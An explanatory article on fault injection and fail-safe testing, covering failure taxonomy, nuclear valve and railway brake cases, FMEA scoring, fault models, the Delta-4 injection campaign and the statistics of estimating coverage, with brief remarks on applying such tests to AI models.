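# Fault injection and fail-safe testing: measuring how systems behave when things go wrong

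## Faults, failures and what a failure test measures

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults into a system to record how it behaves. A tester may flip a bit in a computer's memory, pass a program a value outside its specification, or cut the air supply to a valve. In fail-safe testing, which is narrower, the tester checks that a system that has lost part of its function ends up in a condition where it can do no harm. Engineers use these methods on chips, operating systems and nuclear plants. Di Leo (2013) notes in *Robustness Evaluation of Software Systems through Fault Injection* that safety standards for avionics and car software call for them. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI models.

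Two shut-off valves on a gas pipeline illustrate what a failure test adds to an ordinary performance test. Each valve stands open for years, and its one safety function is to close on command. Suppose each fails about once in a hundred years, but one sticks open when it fails and the other springs closed.

As long as both valves work, tests of normal service cannot distinguish them. Both let the gas through, and both close within the time limit when an operator tries them (Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, use 15 seconds as an example). Their reliability, meaning the continuity of correct service, is the same, but their safety differs. If the valve that fails closed springs shut, the plant loses some production and everyone on the shift knows about it. The valve that sticks open seems to be working, because open is its normal position, until somebody tests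 it or a pipe bursts and the gas keeps coming.

Real valves have both dangerous and safe failures. Lundteigen and Rausand class a failure as dangerous if the valve will not close or leaks when closed, and as safe if it closes too early or will not open. A valve's rate of dangerous failures is λ × d, where λ is its total failure rate and d is the fraction of its failures that are dangerous. Knowing λ is not enough to work out d. For illustration, if two valves both have λ = 0.01 per year, the one with d = 0.9 fails dangerously about once in 111 years, and the one with d = 0.1 once in 1,000 years.

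### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines faults, errors and failures as links in a causal chain, though everyday speech uses the three words more or less interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

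A fault may not produce an error, and an error may not cause a failure. A coding defect in a branch that the program has not entered is a dormant fault, and it becomes active only when some input leads the program there. An active fault produces an error, but the program may overwrite the corrupted value before using it, or redundant copies may outvote it. Users see a failure only if the error reaches the system's interface. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the same sequence can repeat at each level.

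A case from the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin shows each link between a fault and a failure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported it to other plants in *Information Notice No. 88-24* (1988). Compressed air held open a set of valves that help to seal off the reactor's containment, and a small electrically operated solenoid valve controlled the air to each. If the solenoid valve lost power, a spring inside it was meant to block the air supply and vent the line so that the containment valve closed. During a periodic timing test, two of the containment valves lost power but stayed open. The supply pressure was 80 psi (pounds per square inch), but the spring was rated for only 70, so the air pushed the solenoid's core off its seat and kept flowing.

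The fault here was a replacement part whose spring was too weak. It was dormant while the power was on. When the power went out, the fault produced an error, which was pressure in a line that should have been empty. The resulting failure was a valve that stayed open. At the next level up, that open valve was a fault in the containment isolation system, which had a redundant counterpart for each of the two valves in case this happened.

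Functional safety engineers, who work from the international standard IEC 61508, instead place the failure before the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that, in this usage, a failure is the event in which an item loses its function, and a fault is the failed state that follows.

### Random and systematic failures

The fault at Kewaunee came from a design decision rather than wear. The plant had replaced its old solenoid valves, rated at 100 psi, with a model that was better protected against harsh conditions but rated at only 70 psi. The design engineer noticed the lower rating and asked the vendor about it. The vendor replied in writing that the valve would not operate correctly above its rating. The engineer and his supervisor decided that it would leak a little but still work. They were strongly influenced by a mistaken belief that the old valves had also been rated at 70 psi and had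 run well for some 13 years. The package sent to the second reviewer did not include the vendor's letter.

IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. Engineers can count random failures across many identical parts and assign a rate. A systematic failure has no such rate, because it happens whenever, and only when, its triggering condition arises. Lundteigen and Rausand note, however, that if the trigger itself occurs at random, one can argue that the failure does too.

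The distinction matters most for redundancy. If two valves each have an independent 1% chance of failing on demand, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. But if both contain the same weak spring, the second valve adds almost no protection. Software is the extreme case, because code does not wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes. Di Leo cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused Ariane 4 software that could not handle the new rocket's flight conditions.

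Published failure rates tend to blur the distinction between random and systematic failures. Manufacturers report mainly random failures and argue that their development process has dealt with the systematic ones, whereas plant operators experience the two mixed together. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that failure rates in operation are often higher than manufacturers suggest. A component's data sheet may therefore be a poor guide to how often the component fails, and an even poorer guide to how it fails.

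### Safe states and the railway brake

A shut-off valve that springs closed goes to a safe state, a condition in which the system can do no harm. The railway air brake is the classic example. In the simplest design, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to the brake cylinders to press the brakes on, so a burst hose leaves the train without brakes. In George Westinghouse's automatic brake, each carriage has its own reservoir of compressed air, and full pressure in the train pipe keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, either because the driver lowers it or because the train has separated, each carriage applies its brakes with its own stored air.

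Not all British railways welcomed the self-acting brake. In 1879 a speaker in the UK Parliament quoted the chairman of the London and North Western company, who did not believe that any man in his senses would risk his trains with one. He had some reason to be wary, since such a brake also stops the train when only the brake is faulty. Ten years later, disaster struck near Armagh in Ireland when the crew of an excursion train full of Sunday school children divided it on a gradient and the rear carriages ran back down the hill. According to the official report, transcribed by the genealogy site Sinton Family Trees, the train had the non-automatic vacuum brake throughout. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* allowed the Board of Trade to order companies to fit passenger trains with a brake that was "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action".

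Even so, the safe behaviour depends on the rest of the system matching the designer's assumptions. Each carriage had a cock at either end of its air pipe so that shunters could uncouple it without setting off the brakes. If a shunter forgot to reopen a cock after coupling up, the carriages behind it no longer braked when the pipe lost pressure further forward.

Designers can choose the wrong safe state. NRC staff found that the risk from losing compressed air at the Oconee 3 reactor was unusually high, mainly because the designers had picked the wrong "fail safe" position for one valve. The plant later changed it, according to the NRC's 2005 *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Generic Issue 43 and Generic Letter 88-14*.

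Some systems have no safe state within reach. An aircraft cannot stop in the air the way a train can stop on the line, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep delivering the essential function after a fault. Aerospace specifications combine fail-operational (FO) and fail-safe (FS) requirements in sequence. Avizienis and colleagues describe FO/FS, for a system that must keep operating after one fault and go to a safe state after the next, and FO/FO/FS, for one that must keep operating after two. Degraded modes, in which a system keeps some functions and gives up others, fall between continued operation and a safe state and need their own criteria.

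### Announced and silent failures

The valve that sticks open is dangerous partly because nobody knows it has stuck. If it had triggered an alarm, the operators could have shut the line by other means and had the valve repaired. IEC 61508 therefore classifies failures as safe or dangerous and as detected or undetected, and the worst category is "dangerous undetected". Valve failures often fall into this category because valves usually have few self-diagnostics, unlike sensors and the electronics that process their signals.

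Avizienis and colleagues make the same distinction between signaled and unsignaled failures. They reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, though the term more commonly means a wrong result that arrives with no sign of a problem. They also point out that the detection mechanism can itself go wrong, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm. A tester can count false alarms on a healthy system, but can count misses only when failures occur.

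Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, define a fail-safe property for computers that holds whenever the fault has not become active or the system has signaled an error. A machine that reports its own breakdown therefore counts as fail-safe, which is reasonable if a second computer is ready to take over. But a railway brake that lit a warning lamp and did nothing else would also pass. Avizienis and colleagues instead call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Two laboratories could inject the same faults into the same machine and disagree about whether it is fail-safe if one checks for an error signal and the other assesses how serious the consequences are.

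### Three questions, and why two of them need induced faults

A test can try to find out how often a system fails, how it fails, and whether it detects that it has failed. Testers can measure how often it fails by running many copies for a long time under realistic conditions and counting the failures. The other two questions can be answered only with data from occasions when something went wrong. Maintenance records may supply enough of these for parts that break often, such as pumps, but they do not supply enough for a well-built safety system.

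Nuclear plants rarely lose instrument air, the clean compressed air that works valves and controls. The NRC's 2005 assessment cites mean frequencies of 0.0083 losses per year of reactor operation for boiling-water reactors and 0.0115 for pressurized-water reactors, or one in about 120 years and one in about 87. An engineer who wanted to watch a hundred such events, to see how often the valves go where they should, would have to wait roughly 12,000 reactor-years for the first type or 8,700 for the second. The engineer could instead turn off the air deliberately. Arlat and colleagues say fault injection is attractive because it speeds up the occurrence of errors and failures and tests protective mechanisms on the faults they exist to handle.

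Coverage is the probability that a system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred. An injection experiment does not measure how often the fault arises by itself, so Arlat and colleagues stress that coverage must be combined with fault rates from elsewhere to estimate the dependability of the whole system.

Scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may mean little more than that the model is more capable. A test that starts after something has gone wrong, and records what the model does next, might measure something other than general ability, though starting from a failure does not guarantee that.

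Nuclear accident analyses had assumed that equipment which depends on an air supply would either fail safe when it lost the air or keep working on backup air tanks. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-28* (1987) lists 29 actual failures of safety-related systems, accumulated over years, that contradicted this assumption. At Brunswick 2, several main steam isolation valves failed to close because of contaminants in the air. At Susquehanna 1, oil in the air system kept four control rods from going in during an emergency shutdown.

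In August 1988, the NRC's *Instrument Air Supply System Problems Affecting Safety-Related Equipment* asked every nuclear plant to verify "by test" that air-operated safety components perform as expected, including after a loss of the normal air supply. Because such tests could upset a running reactor, plants could wait for a refueling or other scheduled outage. According to the NRC's 2005 assessment, one plant's tests found that many valves and ventilation dampers with backup air tanks would not work as expected after the normal supply was lost. The affected systems included auxiliary feedwater and the cooling water for the emergency diesel generators. The original tank design did not allow for air leaking through the valve actuators and regulators, and the plant had no program of periodic tests that might have caught the problem.

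Turning off the air tests only one of many possible faults. At Kewaunee it would have revealed nothing, because the weak spring could still close the valve when there was no air pressure in the line. The problem appeared only when electric power was lost with the air still on. In its notice on the case, the NRC added that designers plan for a loss of air but may not always consider excessive air pressure. Two months after Kewaunee's report, the operator of Calvert Cliffs Unit 2 told the NRC that a single failure in air pressure regulation could affect several safety systems there. In the harsh conditions after an accident, a regulator could fail in a way that sent high pressure to solenoid valves not rated for it. Neither a test that removes the air nor one that cuts the power while the regulator is working properly can find that fault.

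## Choosing faults to test with failure mode and effects analysis

A large system can go wrong in thousands of ways, so testers have to choose which faults to inject. Many engineers choose using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of how each part can fail and with what consequence. The US military described the method in 1949, and Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). The car industry now requires it.

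### Filling in the table

A team, ideally drawn from several departments, breaks the system into parts and writes down what each part is for. It then lists the ways each part could fail to do its job, which are called failure modes. For each one, the team records the likely cause, the effect on neighboring parts, the effect on the whole system and its users, and anything that already prevents or detects the failure. It then ranks the failure modes so that the worst get attention first. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* applies the same questions to machine-learning components, which have no agreed list of failure modes.

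As an example, a controller keeps a factory tank of cleaning solvent at 60 °C by switching a heater on and off. Above 80 °C the solvent gives off flammable vapor, while solvent that is too cold just cleans badly. The controller relies on one temperature sensor. In the table below, S, O and D are made-up scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (10 is hardest to detect). The last two columns show two ways of ranking the rows.

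| Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Existing detection | S | O | D | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 30 °C too low | Controller heats until the sensor shows 60 °C | Solvent reaches 90 °C; fire risk | None | 10 | 4 | 10 | 400 | High |
| Freezes at 58 °C | Controller never turns the heater off | Solvent keeps getting hotter; fire risk | None | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 | High |
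| Reads 30 °C too high | Controller stops heating at a true 30 °C | Parts come out dirty | None | 4 | 5 | 10 | 200 | Medium |
| Drops out | Controller turns the heater off | Cleaning stops | Missing-signal alarm | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | Low |

Suppose the team adds two safeguards against the two fire risks. One is a cut-out, a separate switch that cuts the heater's power at 75 °C. The other is a check in the controller that turns the heater off and sounds an alarm if the reading has not moved after ten minutes of heating. The solvent warms by about 1 °C a minute, so the reading should rise by about 10 °C in that time. The team then turns each row into an injection test, with a second thermometer in the tank to measure the true temperature.

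| Injected fault | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 30 °C from every reading | Cut-out opens at 75 °C | Heater current is zero before the solvent reaches 80 °C, and stays zero until someone resets the cut-out |
| Hold the reading at 58 °C with the heater on | Frozen-reading check turns the heater off | Heater off and alarm on within 11 minutes, with the cut-out still closed |
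| Add 30 °C to every reading | Heater goes off and the solvent cools | Solvent never rises above its starting temperature |
| Disconnect the sensor | Heater goes off and the alarm sounds | Both happen within 5 seconds, and the heater stays off after reconnection until an operator restarts it |

To write a test, the tester has to decide details that the FMEA row left open. "Freezes," for example, does not specify the value at which the reading sticks. If it sticks at 62 °C instead of 58 °C, the heater never comes on, so the ten-minute check never runs and the solvent goes cold without an alarm. The tester also has to choose when each fault starts and how long it lasts, and one row may need several tests.

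Each row also describes only one failure. Barsalou lists this as a weakness of FMEA, because teams do not consider failures that occur only when several events combine. For example, a sensor that reads low can start a fire if the cut-out has corroded shut, but neither part's row describes that combination.

### Risk priority numbers and their replacement

The risk priority number (RPN) is S × O × D, so it runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams traditionally worked down from the highest number, and some customers demanded action on every row above a threshold. In the tank example, the frozen sensor and the high-reading sensor both have an RPN of 200, though the first could start a fire and the second leaves parts dirty.

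Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. If the team had labeled its worst severity 15 instead of 10, the order of the severities would be the same, but the frozen sensor's RPN would rise to 300 while the other stayed at 200. The frozen sensor would then have a higher priority only because of an arbitrary choice of label.

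Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give another example, drawing on earlier work by Bowles:

| Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN | RPN if severity rises by one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 × 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 × 3 × 8 | 192 | 216 |

The same one-point change adds 64 in the first row and 24 in the second. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. The highest possible value is 1,000 and the next is 900.

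In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American trade body, and the German car industry association VDA merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook (AIAG, 2019). Before that, suppliers to both European and North American car makers had to score their analyses on two different sets of tables, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023). The new handbook replaces the RPN with action priority, a look-up table that assigns high, medium or low to each of the 1,000 combinations of scores. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) lists 318 high, 214 medium and 468 low. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. A team must act on a high priority or justify in writing why the existing controls are enough. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski,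 Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces the table, which gives the frozen sensor a high priority and the high-reading one a medium.

Whether switching from the RPN to action priority saves work depends on the RPN threshold being replaced. Kornek and Bert simulated 10,000 failure modes and found that action priority required 1.7 corrective actions per failure mode, compared with 3.6 for the RPN. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations, but found no difference in the number of actions between using an RPN threshold of 100 and acting on every high and medium priority. Both simulations used randomly generated failures, so they can't show whether teams would fix the right things.

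A look-up table is a sounder way to combine ordinal scores because it needs no arithmetic, but every cell still depends on somebody's judgment. The cells where occurrence is scored 1 matter particularly for failure testing. They give a low priority even when severity and detection are both 10, meaning a potentially fatal failure that nobody would notice. The score of 1 is the team's opinion that the cause will almost never arise. The engineers at Kewaunee believed that their solenoid valve would still work above its rated pressure, and an FMEA team that shared their belief would have had little reason to score that failure above 1.

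Fault injection does not depend on this guess, because the tester supplies the fault. It also replaces the guessed detection score with an observation of whether the system detected anything. The 2019 handbook moves partly in this direction with a supplementary FMEA for "monitoring and system response", which Gray (2019) outlines in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*. This FMEA rates the frequency of a fault separately from how well the system monitors for it. Safety certification uses another version, with failure rates instead of scores.

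### Whether teams find the failures that matter

Ranking failures doesn't help if the dangerous one is missing from the table. To test this, Shebl and her colleagues had two hospital teams from the same National Health Service trust in England analyze the same process of prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups had the same leader, facilitator and ground rules, and each had to reach consensus at every step.

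The two teams mapped much the same process and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the overlap as 17%, counting all 100 entries, though it is about 20% of the 83 different failures. The teams' top five failures were all different. For the 17 shared failures, one team's RPNs totalled 1,165 and the other's 4,518. One team gave the failure of a patient having no intravenous line in place an RPN of 16, and the other gave it 240. Shebl suggests that membership may explain some of these differences, since one team had four pharmacists and the other had two pharmacists and a laboratory manager.

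Besides disagreeing with each other, the teams missed some failures that actually happen. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed and nine were not. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed, although both had listed doses given at the wrong time.

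Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and such a database contains only what staff chose to report. All the incidents compared with the teams' severity scores had caused minor harm or none, so the study does not show that the teams missed the most harmful failures. It also concerns hospital routines, whereas a team analyzing a valve or a resistor has fewer possible failures to consider and often has records of how similar parts failed. Still, the result undermines the idea that a group of experienced people will list every failure from memory, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need other sources of information.

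Staff time also limits the use of FMEA. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate by the same three researchers of 96 staff hours for one hospital FMEA. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the other topics because participants had no time.

### Standard fault models

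A dose that nobody gives is an omission, one of a handful of generic faults that engineers can try on every component or message, whether or not anyone in the room thought of it. The usual ones are:

- Stuck-at: a signal stays at one value whatever the input, like a wire that always reads 1. The frozen sensor is a larger version of this.
- Bit flip: a binary digit in memory or in a processor changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.
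- Omission: an expected output never arrives.
- Delay: the right output arrives too late.
- Wrong value: an output arrives on time but is incorrect.
- Software defect: the code itself contains a mistake, which a tester can imitate by, for example, deleting a function call.

Going through this list step by step would have prompted the hospital teams to ask what happens if a nurse gives no dose. The list works only if the team applies all of it. Kornek and Bert deliberately left omissions out of their template of 75 high-risk failures in radiotherapy because they assumed that staff carry out every step.

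Different fault models can have the same effect. Suppose the tank controller stores the temperature as an eight-bit number, in which 60 is 00111100. Flipping the first bit gives 188, which a simple range check would reject. Flipping the last gives 61, which is harmless here. Flipping the third gives 28, an ordinary temperature that would turn the heater on, just as a low-reading sensor would. The controller corrects itself a moment later if the flip lasts for only one reading, but the solvent may overheat if the flip corrupts a stored calibration value.

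### How the choice of model changes the result

Johansson, Suri and Murphy, in *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether different fault models reveal the same weak spots in the operating system Windows CE .NET. They corrupted values passing between the system and three of its drivers, the programs that run particular pieces of hardware. The three fault models were flipping single bits, substituting awkward values for each data type (such as zero or the largest possible integer), and substituting random values, known as fuzzing. They restarted the system before each run, then corrupted one value once while a set of test programs was running.

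For each service (a function that the driver offers or uses), they calculated the share of injections that crashed or hung the whole system. They call the sum of these shares the driver's diffusion. A driver with higher diffusion is more likely to spread errors.

| Driver | Bit flips | Data-type values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial port | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Network | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
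| Storage card | 1.86 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The storage driver looks like the worst of the three when tested with bit flips, but the best with either of the other methods. A team with time to harden only one driver would pick a different one depending on which test it ran.

Johansson and colleagues explain part of the difference by how plausible the corrupted values were. Many of the vulnerable services take a pointer or a handle, which are numbers that identify a place in memory or an open file. A random number is usually so far off that the system rejects it. Flipping one of the last few bits leaves a number close to the original, which can pass the checks and cause damage later. Four vulnerable services showed up only with bit flips and one only with random values, so no single method found everything. Bit flips were also slow, taking 38 hours for the serial driver compared with about five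 for the data-type values.

As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues combined flips in 11 of the 32 bit positions with ten random values per parameter. The combination found every service that the full sets of bit flips and random values had found, with fewer than half the injections. But they chose the 11 positions after seeing the full results, and they caution that the positions are specific to their setup.

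### Whether injected bugs resemble real ones

These methods imitate the bad values that a buggy driver might pass on, without putting a bug in the driver itself. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such errors do not represent defects in code, and say their own experiment can neither confirm nor refute this. In an earlier study of faulty drivers, Durães and Madeira altered the drivers' code instead.

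Faults injected by altering code should resemble residual faults, the ones that remain after development. Natella (2011) calls this fault representativeness in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*. Bugs scattered at random through a program are a poor sample of residual faults, because many would make the program fail so often that ordinary tests would expose them and developers would fix them before release. Natella therefore selects places in the code where tests are more likely to miss faults, which also reduces the number of experiments.

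Third-party software often comes without source code, so the tester has to insert the bug into the compiled program. The tool may then miss places where a programmer could have made the mistake, or insert a fault that no mistake in the source would have produced. Concurrency faults, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, may appear only under particular timing. To emulate them, Natella's technique has to control when inputs arrive as well as change the code.

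Faults that remain after testing tend to cause failures only rarely, so a tester who injects only these realistic faults may run many experiments in which nothing happens. Cruder faults exercise the error handling far more often, but the share of them that the system survives does not indicate how well it would cope with real bugs.

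## Injecting faults and estimating coverage

Once testers have chosen a fault model, they run a campaign, which is a long series of injection experiments. Arlat and colleagues describe a campaign by four sets, abbreviated to FARM:

- Faults: what the testers inject, including where, when and for how long.
- Activations: the workload and inputs that the system is processing at the time.
- Readouts: what the testers record in each experiment.
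- Measures: the figures they calculate from the experiments, such as coverage.

For the solvent tank, the fault could be subtracting 30 °C from the sensor's readings at random moments, and the activation could be the tank's normal heating and cooling cycle. The readouts would be the true temperature and the heater current. One measure would be the share of injections after which the heater was off before the solvent reached 80 °C.

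The workload determines whether a fault becomes active. If a tester flips a bit that the program never reads, the experiment doesn't test the protective mechanisms, so Arlat and colleagues leave it out when they calculate coverage of errors. They also set a time limit on each experiment and count a system that hasn't signaled an error by then as a miss. Some of these systems might have signaled one later, so measured coverage is slightly lower than actual coverage. An error that goes undetected but causes no trouble before the time limit is harder to classify, because the system may have dealt with it or the error may still be in memory.

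### What each injection method can reach

Testers can inject a hardware fault into the real machine, imitate its effects in software, or simulate the whole machine and inject the fault there. *Alternatives to Fault Injections for Early Safety/Security Evaluations*, by Leveugle, Portolan and colleagues, compares these methods and is the main source for the table below.

| Method | What it can reach | What it disturbs or misses |
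|---|---|---|
| Forcing voltages onto a chip's pins | Signals entering and leaving the real chip | Needs special equipment and a finished machine, which it may damage |
| Radiation | Circuits inside the real chip, including some that no program can address | May damage the chip; testers cannot choose exactly where or when a fault occurs |
| Software | Memory and registers that instructions can address, with the full application and operating system running | Testers have to modify the software; misses circuits that instructions cannot address |
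| Simulation | Any element that the model includes | Leaves the real machine alone, but is slow if detailed and inaccurate if not |

Radiation produces the most realistic faults, but a tester who finds a bug with it can't reproduce the fault to check the repair. Simulation makes every experiment repeatable, and designers can use it before the chip exists. They have to decide how much detail to simulate. Leveugle and colleagues report that simulating a circuit at the level of its registers is at least a hundred times faster than simulating every logic gate, but register-level simulation leaves out timing and how a disturbance spreads from gate to gate.

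Some chips also have built-in test circuits that let an outside computer read and change their internal state. Folkesson and Karlsson, in *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, used these circuits on Thor, a processor made for spacecraft. Their tool stopped the processor when it reached a chosen address, read out its state, flipped one bit, wrote the state back and let the program continue. It injected about one fault every two seconds, far faster than a simulator, but it could reach only 2,250 of the chip's 3,971 internal storage elements, so the results leave out faults in the other 43%.

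Software injection is the cheapest method to set up. Testers can use it on ordinary programs, live services and the stored weights of neural networks. Researchers disagree about how far to trust it as a substitute for hardware faults. Many consider flipping bits in registers too inaccurate even for comparing the resilience of two programs, but *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison* challenges this view with experiments.

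### The Delta-4 campaign

Arlat and colleagues applied their method to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant computer network built in a European research project. Their test network had four computers, or nodes. A controller attached each node to the network and was supposed to disconnect that node if the controller's own hardware went wrong. A communication protocol was supposed to keep the remaining nodes working together.

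The team forced zeros or ones onto the pins of 86 chips in one node's controller, up to three pins at a time. Most of the faults were intermittent because those were the most likely in practice. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of machine time. Current sensors on the injection devices showed that 93% of the faults became active.

The team counted a fault as tolerated if the healthy nodes kept communicating correctly. The table shows the results for three versions of the system as percentages of active faults.

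| Version | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two lost | Three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controller, early protocol | 85.02 | 8.73 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
| Basic controller, revised protocol | 90.32 | 7.79 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Duplicated controller, later protocol | 99.55 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In the early version, about 15% of the faults in one node also knocked healthy nodes off the network, and some took down all of them. The team used these results to debug the protocol, which accounts for the improvement in the second row. They credit the larger improvement in the third row mainly to the new controller, which had two copies of its circuitry so it could check itself. When they tried the later protocol on the old controller, the results barely changed.

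In *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance*, Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996) describe a much smaller set of experiments to find bugs in another Delta-4 protocol, which coordinates several copies of the same program. The protocol's specification had already passed formal verification, a mathematical check that a design has the properties it should. The researchers converted the protocol's state table into a tree of the paths the program could follow, then worked out which faulty message to inject, and when, to send it down a particular path. They ran the first eight experiments largely by hand on a simulator and found two deficiencies.

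One deficiency was a programming mistake in the procedure that validates the signatures exchanged by the copies. After a faulty message, one station should have reached an abort state but did not. The designer already knew that the program sometimes misbehaved, but had struggled to find the cause. Verifying the specification could not have caught this bug, because it was in the code. The other deficiency was a wrong variable in the state table, which the programmers had already corrected in the code. Avresky and colleagues later generated the complete tree, with 27 paths, and found no further faults.

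These eight experiments can't provide an estimate of coverage because Avresky and colleagues chose faults to expose weaknesses. That is the right way to look for bugs, but estimating coverage requires injecting a representative sample of the faults the system will meet in service.

### Why coverage limits redundancy

Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced coverage in 1969 while modeling the reliability of self-repairing computers. They needed it because a spare is useful only if the system detects that the main unit has failed and switches over correctly.

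Suppose a system has two units, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails with probability p during a mission, independently of the other, and c is the probability that the system handles the failure of one unit correctly. The system can fail in two ways:

- Both units fail, with probability p².
- Exactly one unit fails, with probability 2p(1 − p), and the system mishandles it, with probability 1 − c.

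The total probability of system failure is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Coverage c | Probability of system failure | Improvement over a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 0.99 | about 0.0003 | about 34 times |
| 0.9 | about 0.0021 | about 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | none |

Even at 99% coverage, two thirds of the system's failures come from single faults it mishandled. At 50%, the second unit has no benefit, and below that the pair is less reliable than one unit alone, because two units have twice as many opportunities for a first failure.

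Better components help less when coverage is imperfect. Halving the component failure probability p cuts the probability of system failure to a quarter with perfect coverage, but only to about half at c = 0.9. Extra recovery mechanisms can even reduce reliability. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) considers a system that keeps a component in service after an apparently transient error. If error detection is not nearly perfect, this can make the system less reliable than discarding the component would, because the error may persist undetected.

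The formula leaves out how long the system takes to react, though a second fault could arrive while it is still handling the first. Arlat and colleagues included this delay in a model of a two-unit system of the kind considered for French railway signaling. They found that the delay usually matters much less than the share of faults the system eventually handles, because the time between faults is so much longer than the time needed to process one.

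### How many injections are enough

If the tester draws n faults at random and the system handles k of them, the estimated coverage is k/n. The last version of Delta-4 handled all but 18 of 4,019 active faults, which gives an estimate of 99.55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.34% to 99.70%.

Predicted reliability varies widely even across that narrow interval. Under their more optimistic assumptions, Arlat and colleagues calculated that the network would last 2,000 times as long as a single node before its first failure, but this figure ranges from 800 to 4,000 across the confidence interval for coverage. The range is wide because reliability depends on the share of faults that the system mishandles, which could be as low as 0.30% or as high as 0.66%.

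Showing very high coverage takes many injections even if the system never fails. The NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), on the instrumentation and control systems of nuclear plants, derives the number. If the true coverage is c, the probability that the system handles all n faults is cⁿ. To claim coverage of at least c with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough injections to bring this probability down to 5%:

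n = ln(0.05) / ln(c)

This is 299 injections for c = 0.99, 2,995 for 0.999, and 29,956 for 0.9999, all without a failure. At Delta-4's five minutes per experiment, the 29,956 injections would take more than 100 days. If the system failed once, the tester would need about 47,000 injections in total to claim coverage of at least 0.9999.

The NRC report also gives a looser rule of thumb, in which the number of injections is 10 to the power of the number of nines in the claimed coverage, so a claim of 0.9999 needs 10,000 injections. By the report's formula, 10,000 injections without a failure support that claim with only 63% confidence.

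### Weighting by what happens in service

These calculations assume that the sample reflects how often each fault occurs in service. The full definition of coverage is a weighted sum:

c = Σ P(f) × y(f)

Here P(f) is the probability that a fault, when one occurs, is fault f, and y(f) is 1 if the system handles f and 0 if it does not. Testers often don't know P(f), so they give every fault the same chance of being selected. This biases the coverage estimate if the system handles common faults better or worse than rare ones.

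Suppose 90% of faults in service are brief memory errors, of which the system handles 99.9%, and the other 10% are power disturbances, of which it handles 90%. Its true coverage is 98.9%, but a tester who injected equal numbers of each would estimate 95%. If the system handled power disturbances better than memory errors, the same test would overestimate its coverage. The NRC report suggests that real systems usually handle common faults better because designers concentrate on them, so equal sampling would underestimate coverage, which is the safer error. But it describes this as a practical judgment and found no study that had checked it.

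The inputs need weighting too. Folkesson and Karlsson used Quicksort on the Thor processor to sort seven numbers from 25 different starting orders, and injected 4,000 faults for each order. The program, processor and type of fault stayed the same. The share of faults that led to an undetected wrong result ranged from 7.80% for one starting order to 13.67% when the numbers began in reverse order. The margins of error were about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Folkesson and Karlsson therefore define overall coverage as an average across inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in operation.

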